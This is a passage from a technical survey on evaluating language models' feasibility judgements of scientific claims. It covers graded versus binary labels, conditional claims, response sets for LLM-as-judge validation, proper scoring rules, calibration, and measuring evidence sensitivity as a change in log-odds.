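All four rows come from the same 600 ratings, but a binary test would have produced only one of them, depending on how strict the model was. An evaluator who saw the top row in one evidence condition and the bottom row in another would wrongly conclude that discrimination had fallen by a third, from 1.26 to 0.85. The ratings also provide the slope (0.80 here) needed to calculate the adjusted measure d_a, which is almost the same at every cut.

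The evaluator compares evidence conditions by drawing a curve for each. If the evidence only moved the thresholds, the new points will lie elsewhere on the old curve. If it improved discrimination, the curve will move towards higher hit rates and lower false-alarm rates. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.76 in this example. Unlike d′ and d_a, AUC doesn't require support to be normally distributed.

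The method needs both feasible and infeasible claims, which rules out REASONS. The claims also need to be hard enough that models don't get nearly all of one kind right. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) built its curves by asking models whether items were imagined or perceived and how confident they were, then making each confidence rating positive or negative depending on the answer. In one experiment, the models correctly identified almost all the imagined items, so the curves differed only in their false-alarm rates. The study attributes the differences in area to the threshold rather than to discrimination.

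Signed ratings have a practical advantage for feasibility tests because they give the evaluator both the forced label and a scale. But a level that models rarely use gives an unreliable point on the curve. Cacioli made curves by sorting the probabilities of models' answers into 20 bins. For Mistral, switching from bins of equal width to bins with equal numbers of answers changed measured discrimination by an average of 0.45, because some of the equal-width bins were nearly empty. The area under the curve was much more stable.

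### Reading the probability of every rating

When a provider reveals the probabilities behind an answer, an evaluator can see how likely each rating was, not just which one the model would have chosen. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) tested four small Qwen2.5 models on 100 statements, some of which expressed a cause and effect. The prompt stopped just before the answer, and Katz recorded the probability of each possible next word or number.

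The four models' average accuracy ranged from 53% to 77% with binary answers, and a model could have scored 63% by always answering "not causal". With five- and nine-point scales, the most likely rating fell on the correct side of the midpoint for 81% to 89% of statements. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the scales clearly didn't remove the distinction the binary labels were meant to capture.

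The pattern of probabilities was also informative. For a statement that heavy rain caused flooding, higher ratings were generally more likely. For "Students who study more tend to get better grades", which describes a correlation, the most likely ratings tended to be in the middle. Katz summarises the spread with entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of rating i. Entropy is zero when one rating has all the probability and highest when every rating is equally likely. It can therefore distinguish between two models whose average rating is 3 when one gives nearly all the probability to 3 and the other spreads it evenly from 1 to 5. A single "uncertain" label would combine the first model's clear preference for the middle rating with the second model's lack of any preference.

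However, a rating with low entropy can still be wrong. In another of Katz's tests, the smallest model was confident but wrong about whether "bug" referred to software. The method also works best with single digits, because some models split a number such as 10 into several pieces. Katz tested one family of models on specially written statements, and didn't compare the results with ratings that models produced in the ordinary way.

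### Running both formats

An evaluator who wants a graded scale should first define each level, ideally with a range of probabilities. For example, "uncertain" could mean a 25% to 75% chance that the claim is feasible. The evaluator should also specify whether the label describes the evidence or the model's own ability, because models may not distinguish the two. When Ling and colleagues asked models why they had answered "Unknown" to questions with definite answers, the models attributed the answer to the question rather than to their own ability at least 94.6% of the time. Irrelevant claims need a separate label, and so do claims whose answer is "it depends".

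Label definitions probably won't stop models from hedging. Fu and colleagues wrote two sets, one neutral and one that explicitly mentioned thin or mismatched evidence. With four labels, switching between the sets changed macro-F1 by less than 0.06, whereas adding the extra labels lowered it by about 0.3.

The next step is to use both formats for every claim in every evidence condition, in separate conversations so that one answer can't influence the other. With 615 claims, four evidence conditions, two formats and two runs of each, that takes 9,840 answers per model. Comparing the two runs shows whether ratings vary more by chance than binary labels do. Comparing the formats shows whether the apparent effect of evidence depends on the format. If outcomes improve discrimination by a similar amount in both, the extra categories didn't create the improvement.

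This design measures the added variation directly, but it needs more data because the evaluator is comparing two effects, each with its own error. If those errors are independent and about equal, the evaluator needs twice as many claims to match the precision of a single comparison.

To compare the formats directly, the evaluator has to merge the collected ratings into two labels. The middle level is difficult to assign because it belongs to neither. CalBrief includes a rule-based system that also chose among the four labels, and its macro-F1 after merging was 0.303 when "uncertain" counted as "weak" but 0.529 when it counted as "moderate". An evaluator who tried several rules and published the best result could make almost any scale look good. Evaluators should therefore fix the rule before the test and report results for the alternatives as well. A scale with an even number of levels avoids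 this problem, but it again forces a choice on claims in the middle.

Finally, the evaluator should publish how often the model used each level, separately for feasible and infeasible claims and for each evidence condition. A five-level scale gives ten numbers per condition, like those in the example of 600 ratings. Readers can use them to draw the ROC curve, try another merging rule or apply a different penalty. They can also see whether new evidence moved ratings towards the right answer or only to the middle of the scale.

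## Labelling claims that hold only under some conditions

An expert may put a claim in the middle of a scale because its truth depends on a condition it leaves out, even if the expert is sure of the answer under each condition. For example, "Drinking more water lowers blood pressure" could be true of an extra litre a day and false of an extra glass. Stating the dose would settle the answer. If an expert gives a 60% chance to a claim that already states the dose, only more evidence can resolve the uncertainty.

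The difference is easy to miss because a missing condition can also produce a probability. If w is the chance that the claim refers to a litre, then:

P(feasible) = w × P(feasible at a litre) + (1 − w) × P(feasible at a glass)

Suppose w is 0.6 and early evidence makes the effect 80% likely at a litre and 30% likely at a glass. The overall probability is (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.3), or 60%. Large trials then show that a litre works and a glass doesn't. The probabilities for the two doses become 1 and 0, but the overall probability is still 60%, even though we now know whether each dose works.

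The real water claim has both problems. The trials conflict even at larger doses, so stating the dose would still leave some doubt.

### What goes wrong in a shared category

In an invented example, experts label 200 claims "uncertain". For 100 of them the evidence is inconclusive, and for the other 100 the answer depends on a condition that the claim doesn't state. An evaluator then shows two models new trial results that settle the first group but can't settle the second.

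| | Labels changed where evidence was inconclusive | Labels changed where a condition was missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Model A uses the results correctly. Model B doesn't use half of the useful results and treats others as settling claims that still don't specify a dose. With a single "uncertain" category, both models get the same score for evidence sensitivity.

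Using one label for both conditional and unresolved claims also misleads users. If the answer depends on the dose, the label "uncertain" may lead them to wait for more research when they could simply choose a dose.

### Writing the condition into the claim

The easiest remedy is to state the conditions in the claim, as in "Drinking an extra 1.1 litres of water a day for twelve weeks lowers adults' systolic blood pressure." The label stays binary and raters do no extra work. Agreement should rise, because experts who had assumed different doses now judge the same claim. Costello and colleagues require this kind of precision in SFBench.

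A claim can still be unclear after the dose is specified. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the text lacks the context needed to show what the writer meant, from vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined. The missing dose makes the water claim ambiguous. The word "lowers" makes it vague, since some experts would count a fall of 1 mm Hg and others wouldn't, so the evaluator also has to state the smallest fall that counts.

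Stating a claim's conditions precisely has two drawbacks. A model may recognise a trial from its dose and length and recall the result instead of judging the claim. The claim also no longer tests whether a model notices that a condition is missing, which models may find harder than applying a condition they have been given.

*ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) tests something close to the ability to label conditional claims. It contains questions about long documents, and some of the answers apply only under certain conditions. The people who wrote the questions didn't know the answers, so they couldn't tell which conditions to mention. The models of the time did badly, especially at selecting the conditions.

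*KGCaRe* (2026) uses the dataset to test a method for answering such questions, and notes that the relevant conditions are often spread over several sections of the document. The paper lists four kinds of answer: yes or no, a passage from the text, a conditional answer, and "not answerable" when the document lacks the information. A model that answers "it depends" to an unanswerable question is therefore wrong, and an evaluator of scientific claims could adopt the same rule.

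### One version for each condition

The evaluator can also split the claim into versions for one glass, one litre and two litres, and give each a binary label. This shows whether a model's answer changes with the amount.

*John is 50 years old, can his son be 65?* (Gupta, Varshney and colleagues, 2023) introduces FeasibilityQA, a dataset that tests whether models can judge what is possible in everyday situations. In one item, Joshua sells 273 things for at least a dollar each, so he could have made 300 dollars but not 260. Each of the 1,536 situations comes with one true and one false statement. A stricter score, pairwise accuracy, counts a situation as correct only if the model judges both statements correctly.

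Because the two statements always have opposite labels, a model that gets exactly one right must have given both the same answer. The share of such pairs is therefore:

share of pairs with the same answer = 2 × (accuracy − pairwise accuracy)

GPT-3, the strongest model in the study but now obsolete, scored 63% on single statements and 43% on pairs, so it gave the same answer to both statements in about 40% of situations. After seeing one solved example, it scored 58% and 18%. Its accuracy on single statements fell by only five points, but it now gave the same answer to both statements in about 80% of situations. Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to the example's label, which strongly influenced the answers. In the water case, a model that answers "feasible" for both a glass and a litre would show no sign of using the dose.

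Seven computer science students, all authors on the paper, each wrote about 700 FeasibilityQA questions over three months. A different student checked each set, and the group then cross-checked everything and dropped some questions with low agreement. The final set has 4,608 questions, so they probably dropped about 6%. The same process would remove more items from a set of scientific claims, because arithmetic or common sense settles most FeasibilityQA questions but would not settle a dispute about blood pressure.

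The main drawback of splitting a claim is that each version needs evidence for its own reference label, and none of the trials tested one extra glass. The number of versions also grows quickly. Two doses, two levels of usual intake and two measures of blood pressure make eight versions. These aren't independent, so confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole claims with all their versions.

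### Letting raters accept both answers

Editing and splitting work only if the evaluator knows which condition matters. When the evaluator doesn't know, raters can mark every answer they find reasonable, a format that Guerdan and colleagues call a response set. A rater who thinks the water claim depends on the dose can mark both "feasible" and "infeasible".

Forced answers can't replace this information. Let a be the share of experts who accept only "feasible", b the share who accept both answers, and f the share of that second group who pick "feasible" when they have to choose. Then:

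share answering "feasible" = a + f × b

Suppose 60% of experts answer "feasible". Perhaps 60% accept only that answer and 40% accept only "infeasible", which is a genuine dispute. Or perhaps 20% accept only "feasible" and the other 80% accept both answers and split evenly between them, so nobody rejects "feasible". Asking more experts would make the 60% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. Even knowing f wouldn't be enough, because one observed share can't determine both a and b.

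The general theorem assumes that raters make no mistakes. Under that assumption, forced answers reveal what raters would accept if and only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that every set of answers a rater might accept has its own option. A yes-or-no task becomes fully specified if the evaluator adds "maybe" and tells raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Without that instruction, some raters would choose "maybe" and others would still pick yes or no.

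Comparisons between models can go wrong for the same reason. This example adapts one from the paper:

| | Accepts only "feasible" | Accepts only "infeasible" | Accepts both | Says "feasible" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Model Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Model W | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

When forced to choose one label, experts who accept both answers pick "infeasible", while both models pick "feasible". Model Z's forced labels then match the experts' perfectly, and model W's are ten points off. But Z never accepts "feasible" alone, while W accepts exactly the answers the experts accept and differs only in which one it picks when it accepts both. Someone applying signal detection analysis to W's labels could easily mistake this difference for a lower threshold.

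### The toxicity case study

Guerdan and colleagues studied judge models, which are language models that replace people in rating other systems' output. Developers usually choose a judge by how often it matches the most common human answer. The first version of the paper tested this practice on Civil Comments, a set of online comments that people rated for toxicity.

Each rater had to choose a single answer, and the team sorted these answers into "very toxic", "toxic" and a combined category for "not toxic" and "hard to say". Nobody had collected response sets, which list every answer a rater would accept, so the team assumed a value, β, for the chance that a rater in the combined category would also have accepted "toxic". A comment counted as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept a toxic label. The table shows how often two of the five judges agreed with the raters' decision.

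| Assumed β | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The usual method picks Claude at every value of β because it uses only forced answers. At a β of 0.3, Claude agrees with the raters on 55% of decisions and Mistral Small on 84%, so the chosen judge is 34% worse than the best one. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models and reports a largest shortfall of 31%.

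The first version also shows that response sets reconstructed from forced answers can lead to a worse choice of judge than the forced answers themselves. For values of β up to 0.2, Mistral Small had the lowest mean squared error between its response sets and the raters', although Claude was the better judge. At a β of zero, choosing Mistral Small over Claude would have cut agreement from 61% to 6%.

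Mistral Small's scores are also suspicious because they look like those of a judge that calls every comment toxic. Such a judge agrees with the raters exactly as often as the raters' own decision is "toxic". According to an appendix to a later version, the team chose comments with an observed agreement level between 20% and 50%. If this means the share of raters who called a comment toxic, and the first version used a similar sample, then a β of 0.4 raises even the lowest share to 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52. Every comment then counts as toxic, and a judge that always answers "toxic" gets a perfect score. The case study is good evidence that the ranking depends on β, but it does little to show that Mistral Small was the better judge.

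Nobody measured β for the human raters. To argue that 0.3 was plausible, the team calculated β from the judges' own answers in the two formats, but these judges were language models. Their values varied about tenfold, from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.44 for Mistral Small, with Claude at 0.32. The assumption also works in only one direction, because it excludes the possibility that raters who chose "toxic" would have accepted "not toxic".

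The rest of the evidence comes from simulations with 50 artificial judges and 100 items. Measures based on matching labels led to poor choices of judge when people and judges broke ties in opposite directions. They worked about as well as other measures when both broke ties the same way or the task was fully specified. One rating per item on a fully specified task gave results as good as three ratings per item on an underspecified one. This may not hold for real experts, whose mistakes won't follow the simulated pattern.

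### What response sets cost

An evaluator of scientific claims can estimate β instead of assuming it by asking some experts for both a forced answer and a response set. Guerdan and colleagues simulate this with 200 paired ratings and report that it works well in their setting. But if 100 of the 200 forced answers are "infeasible" and 30% of those experts would also accept "feasible", the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 21% to 39%. In the toxicity study, the best judge changed at a β somewhere between 20% and 30%, so a close comparison may need several times as many pairs.

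Raters need not take longer to give response sets for a yes-or-no question. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that response sets may even be easier, because raters don't have to choose between two answers they find equally reasonable. But a five-point scale allows 31 possible sets, and the team reduced one such scale to two labels because eight ratings per item were too few to estimate that many. Even with two labels, one to three ratings per claim give a poor estimate of what experts accept.

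Scoring also becomes more complicated when a question can have several correct answers. FeasibilityQA includes 1,536 questions that ask for every feasible answer, and 61% of them have more than one. At its best, GPT-3 found 70% of the correct options but gave exactly the right set for only 37% of questions. Exact-match scoring gives a model that misses one reasonable answer the same score as one that gets everything wrong, so the evaluator should also report how often the model accepts each option. The evaluator should measure agreement between raters option by option too, since an expert who marks "feasible" and one who marks both labels partly agree.

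Response sets still don't show why a rater accepted both answers. One expert may mark both because the water claim doesn't specify a dose, while another may do so because the trials conflict. A "maybe" option has the same problem unless its definition excludes one of these reasons.

### Asking what would change the answer

The most informative and most expensive option is to ask experts which conditions would change their answer. For the water claim, an expert might write "infeasible for one glass" or "feasible only for people who drink very little". A reply such as "I'd want a larger trial" would instead show that the expert lacks evidence.

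Research on defeasible inference offers a way to turn free-text replies, which are hard to score, into binary labels. A conclusion is defeasible if new information can weaken it. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives the example of a reader who is told that people are sitting around a rectangular table and concludes that they are probably having a work meeting, but no longer thinks so after learning that they are toddlers. Rudinger and colleagues introduced a dataset of such cases in 2020. It extends three earlier collections, according to *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024). Given a starting text and a possible conclusion, a model has to label an added sentence as strengthening or weakening the conclusion.

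"The extra water is one glass a day" should weaken the water claim, and "the extra water is a litre a day" should strengthen it. The label records a direction of change, so experts don't have to agree on the claim itself. An expert who gives the claim a 40% chance and another who gives it 70% can both say that one glass a day makes it less likely. This suits comparisons of evidence sensitivity, because the evaluator can check whether each model's probability moves in the labelled direction, though the label doesn't show how far it should move.

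Crowdworkers made the original labels by writing a sentence to fit a given target, either "strengthen" or "weaken". Writers working this way may favour obvious cases or reveal the target through their wording, so an evaluator who copies the method should ask other experts to label the finished sentences without seeing the target. The workers also had no instructions about which part of the conclusion to address, which could produce misleading items for causal claims. For example, "The participants also started a blood pressure drug" makes a fall in pressure more likely but weakens the case that water caused it.

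Agreement is hardest to measure when experts list the conditions themselves. One expert may name the dose and another the person's usual intake, and both may be right, so a low overlap between their lists doesn't mean they disagree. Checking a proposed condition is easier, judging by how often the two reviewers in the biomedical study by Zhang, Ma and colleagues agreed.

The evaluator can save time by asking for conditions only on claims whose response sets suggest a problem, such as those where an expert marked both answers. If three experts each spend three minutes per claim listing conditions, 615 claims take about 92 hours in total. If only 15% of the claims need conditions, the work takes about 14 hours. The evaluator can then add the most frequently named condition to each of those claims, or split the claim by that condition, and return to binary labels.

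## Asking for probabilities and scoring them against binary labels

Once a claim has a definite answer, a binary label can record it, but the model can still reply with a probability. If the claim turned out to be false, a model that gave it a 60% chance was closer than one that gave it 95%, and an evaluator can measure the difference. This scoring doesn't need the richer annotations that Mohammadi and colleagues found missing from their datasets.

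Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the standard measures of calibration need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgement for each answer, and that most benchmarks already provide both. They also checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration.

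### Two proper scores

Let p be the stated probability that a claim is feasible, and let y be 1 if the reference label is "feasible" and 0 if it is "infeasible". For each claim:

Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = −ln(p) if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0

The evaluator averages either score over all the claims, and lower is better. Many papers call the log score "cross-entropy" or "log loss".

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. Suppose a model holds a probability q but states p. Its expected Brier score is:

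q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the answer, and the second is zero only when p equals q. For the log score, the slope of the expected score with respect to p is (p − q) / [p(1 − p)]. The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected score is again lowest at p = q.

Some reasonable-looking scores don't have this property. If the evaluator used the plain distance between p and y, where lower is better, a model with a true probability of 0.7 would get an expected score of 0.42 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1, so it would do best by exaggerating.

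The two scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a false claim gets a probability of 0.99, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.6. At 0.999 the Brier score barely changes but the log score rises to 6.9, and at 1 the log score is infinite. An evaluator who uses the log score therefore has to cap the probabilities and report the cap. Errors in the reference labels also affect the log score more. In a set of 615 claims, one claim wrongly labelled false, with a stated probability of 0.999, adds 0.011 to the average log score but less than 0.002 to the average Brier score. The Brier score is the safer main measure for Matter-of-Fact, where 1% of labels were still in dispute after the final expert check.

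### The same labels with different scores

Suppose two models give identical labels to ten claims, and seven of the labels are correct. The first model always gives its label a probability of 0.9, so its Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. The second always gives 0.7 and scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. A third model answers 0.5 to every claim and also scores 0.25. The first model's labels are useful, but its probabilities, taken at face value, are no better than the third model's, which carry no information.

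For a model that is right a share a of the time and always states the same confidence c in its label, the general formula is:

Brier score = a(1 − a) + (c − a)²

If a model is right a fraction a of the time and always states confidence c in its answers, its Brier score on a balanced set is no better than that of a constant 0.5 once c reaches 2a − 0.5. The best model that Jansen and colleagues tested on Matter-of-Fact was right 72% of the time, so it would do no better than a constant 0.5 if it always stated 94% confidence.

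A low score can come from well-chosen numbers or from separating feasible claims from infeasible ones. To tell these apart, the evaluator groups the claims by stated probability and splits the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + f(1 − f)

calibration error = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)²

resolution = Σ wₖ(fₖ − f)²

Here wₖ is the share of claims in group k, pₖ is their stated probability, fₖ is the share of those claims that are feasible, and f is the share of all claims that are feasible. The last term, f(1 − f), is the same for every model on a given dataset. The split is exact when all claims in a group have the same stated probability and approximate when a group covers a range of probabilities.

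Suppose five of the ten claims are feasible, and the two models label six claims "feasible" (four of them correctly) and four "infeasible" (three of them correctly).

| Model | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Resolution | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on its label | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 on its label | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.04 |
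| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models have the same resolution because they sort the claims in the same way, but the first model's poor calibration cancels all of that benefit. Ten claims are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to judge a real model. A model whose 90% answers are right nine times in ten in the long run would still get at least three out of ten wrong about 7% of the time.

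The last column is the measure that papers most often report. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated and observed frequencies:

ECE = Σ wₖ|pₖ − fₖ|

ECE is useful alongside a Brier score but misleading on its own, because it leaves out resolution and so ranks the model that always answers 0.5 first. The same problem arises on easy benchmarks, where a uniformly confident model can get a deceptively low ECE (*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, 2026). ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the predictions, but this seems to be a smaller problem. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared two ways of measuring confidence and found that switching between ECE estimators changed the difference between the two measures by only 0.005 to 0.027 on average.

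### Two frontier models on biological hypotheses

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) scores models' probabilities against binary labels. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains hypotheses such as "drug D lowers the activity of gene G in cell line C". The model reads up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and states the probability that a hidden experiment supported the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses were supported, and the test set has 2,000 hypotheses from each of three areas of biology.

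Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But neither model's Brier score was significantly better than 0.25, the score for assigning every hypothesis a probability of 0.5.

The models' main fault was stating probabilities of support that were too low. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but it is closer to a strict threshold in signal detection theory, because the models leaned towards "not supported" rather than towards 50%. The low probabilities may have been sensible, since only about 9% or 10% of measurements were positive in the source data for two of the three areas, before the researchers balanced the test set. Telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration modestly but made their ranking worse.

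Other remedies worked better. Fitting a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies removed most of the calibration error, though it needs labelled claims and can't change the ranking. The team also trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on proper scores, and the best version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUC of 0.820. When the team trained a version on two areas and tested it on the third, good calibration carried over but the ability to rank hypotheses did not. This suggests that calibration is easier to repair than ranking.

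### Asking for a number

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. This measures the model's stated probability, and it works with any model, including those whose providers hide the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

The question should be "What is the probability that this claim is feasible?" rather than "How confident are you in your answer?", because Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

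Small models often give numbers that carry almost no information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with three to nine billion parameters that state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models vary their answers more but still tend to give a few round numbers. On EDB-Bio, every model that wrote its probability as text used fewer than 100 distinct values across 13,056 answers. Rounding can hide a small effect of evidence, because the model may answer 70% both with and without it.

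The reported number may also leave out information the model has. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card. The team trained simple linear models to predict the hidden facts from the language models' internal activity. In four of five comparisons, these predictions were more accurate than the language models' stated beliefs.

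How stated confidence compares with token probabilities also depends on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found the two about equally well calibrated on exam questions in English. In African languages, stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.561 compared with 0.429 for token probabilities.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models didn't abstain more often when the penalty made abstaining worthwhile, so an evaluator can't use stated probabilities to predict when a model will choose an "uncertain" option.

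Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They measured the confidence behind each hedging phrase by sampling more answers and checking how often these contradicted the original. They then used a phrase's average confidence on part of a dataset to predict its confidence elsewhere. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on the rest of that dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, partly because its phrases all had similar confidence levels. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, use the log score to learn what probability each phrase should stand for in a given model. Asking the model for a probability is easier, because their method needs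 labelled answers.

### Reading token probabilities

If the provider reveals token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the model's probability of answering "feasible", as in the two-letter method for drawing histograms. This probability measures what the model would write next, and because it is continuous, small changes remain visible.

The evaluator can also combine this method with a stated number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin its answer with "0." and reads the probability P(d) of each possible next digit:

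confidence = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

A model equally torn between 6 and 9 would write one of them, but the formula gives 0.80.

Token probabilities depend heavily on the surrounding text. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four datasets of short factual questions. They kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the prompt placed before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The AUC, which measures how well the probabilities rank correct answers above incorrect ones, rose from 0.568 to 0.757. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the choice of prompt changed whether token probabilities or the model's stated numbers had the higher AUC.

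Those were free-text answers, and a feasibility test with two letters should be less fragile. In a multiple-choice version, changing the prompt moved the AUC comparison by 0.043 on average and never reversed it, but the change still had a large effect on ECE for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The evaluator should therefore read the probability in the same prompt under every evidence condition and change only the evidence.

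Training a model to be a helpful assistant can also make its token probabilities less well calibrated, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that asking such models to state their confidence as a number can work better. The African-language results suggest the opposite, so neither method is always best. Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The reasoning usually reaches an answer before the model writes the final letter, so a probability near 1 may only mean that the letter matches the reasoning.

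### Repeating the question and counting answers

The third method is to ask for a label many times and use the share of "feasible" answers as the probability. This share measures how stable the model's choice is under random sampling. The method requires only the final labels, but the temperature must be high enough for the answers to vary meaningfully.

Counting adds noise. If a model would answer "feasible" with probability p, using the share from n runs instead of p itself raises the expected Brier score by:

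p(1 − p) / n

With five runs and a model that gives each answer half the time, the increase is 0.05, which is more than the gap between 0.25 and 0.21 in the ten-claim example. With twenty-five runs, it falls to 0.01. If every run gives the same answer, the estimated probability is exactly 0 or 1, which can also make the log score infinite.

For reasoning models, a stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than agreement between a few repeated runs does. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this separation by AUC. On a set of university-level mathematics questions, agreement between two runs had an AUC of 0.659, and a single stated confidence had 0.788. On simpler school problems, the figures were 0.633 and 0.687. Stated confidence improved further when the researchers sampled it several times and combined the results.

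More runs remove the noise but not a consistent error. A model that mislabels a claim every time gets a probability of 1 for the wrong answer. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) found a related pattern when they asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, to describe sets of probabilities in words. The models generally chose the same description each time, but their descriptions often didn't follow the order of the numbers.

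Averaging several stated probabilities per claim is a sensible default for a feasibility test. Five answers for each of 615 claims under each of four evidence conditions come to 12,300 answers per model. Token probabilities are worth adding where they are available, and researchers can then choose between the two methods by comparing their Brier scores on these claims.

### Evidence sensitivity as a change in log-odds

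With a probability in each condition, the evaluator can measure evidence sensitivity directly:

change = log-odds with the evidence − log-odds with the claim alone

This formula uses no reference label, so it works for claims that nobody has settled. It also captures silent shifts such as the germanium model's fall from 95% to 60%. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, use the same difference to compare any two answers, and Igoe and colleagues call it the weight of evidence. They report it in decibans, where a rise of 10 multiplies the odds by ten, so the germanium shift is −11 decibans.

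Measuring changes in probability in log-odds instead of percentage points avoids one misreading. A 90% risk can rise by at most 10 points, so equally strong evidence moves it less upward than downward. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found that bad news changed models' risk estimates more than equally strong good news. The room available for estimates to move partly explained this difference for weak evidence, but not for moderate or strong evidence. With strong evidence, bad news caused the larger proportional change in 67% of comparisons and good news in 27%.

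But the scale is very sensitive near its ends. A change from 99% to 99.9% is a shift of 2.3, nearly as large as the germanium shift, yet it may only reflect how a model rounds. Capping probabilities at 0.001 and 0.999, as Igoe and colleagues do, limits the size of such shifts. Reruns are also necessary, because random variation increases the average size of the changes even when the evidence has no effect.

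Asking a model for two separate probabilities is safer than asking it directly how strong the evidence is. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), answers to direct requests for the log-likelihood ratio were inflated and often had the wrong sign.

A large change in log-odds can still be a mistake. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models problems with proposed answers, some of which were wrong, and separately asked the models to check those answers. On logic problems, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when checking, so their log-odds moved a long way in the wrong direction. The evidence in these tests was somebody else's answer rather than an experimental result, but a model that accepts whatever the prompt contains would also look highly sensitive in a feasibility test.

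The binary labels can show whether the changes in probability were justified. Igoe and colleagues compare hypotheses that started from similar stated probabilities. If new evidence raises the stated odds of some hypotheses tenfold, their odds of turning out to be supported should be ten times those of hypotheses whose probability hardly moved. The slope β summarises this match. It is 1 when the changes are the right size and below 1 when they are too large.

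Every model had a β below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3 answering without written reasoning, so its changes in probability were about eight times too large. The best-calibrated trained model reached 0.89, and the frontier models fell in between. Random variation in the answers also lowers β, so these figures overstate how much the models overreacted. On average, supporting results raised every model's probability and contradicting results lowered it.

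The same data could test whether models "overcommit" on partial evidence, which Mohammadi and colleagues could not establish from labels. A model that reverts to uncertainty when it sees half the experiments will give probabilities closer to 50%, while a model that overcommits will give probabilities closer to 0% or 100% and its calibration error will rise. If the difference between a claim's Brier scores in two conditions has a standard deviation of 0.2, then 615 claims are enough to reliably detect an average difference of about 0.023.

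### Comparing changes with Bayes' rule

An evaluator can also check a model's changes against its own assumptions. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, do this with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC). Bayes' rule says that evidence should change the odds between two possibilities by the ratio of how likely the evidence is under each:

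expected change = ln [P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)]

observed change = ln [P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence)] − ln [P(A) / P(B)]

The BCC is the correlation between the two across many cases.

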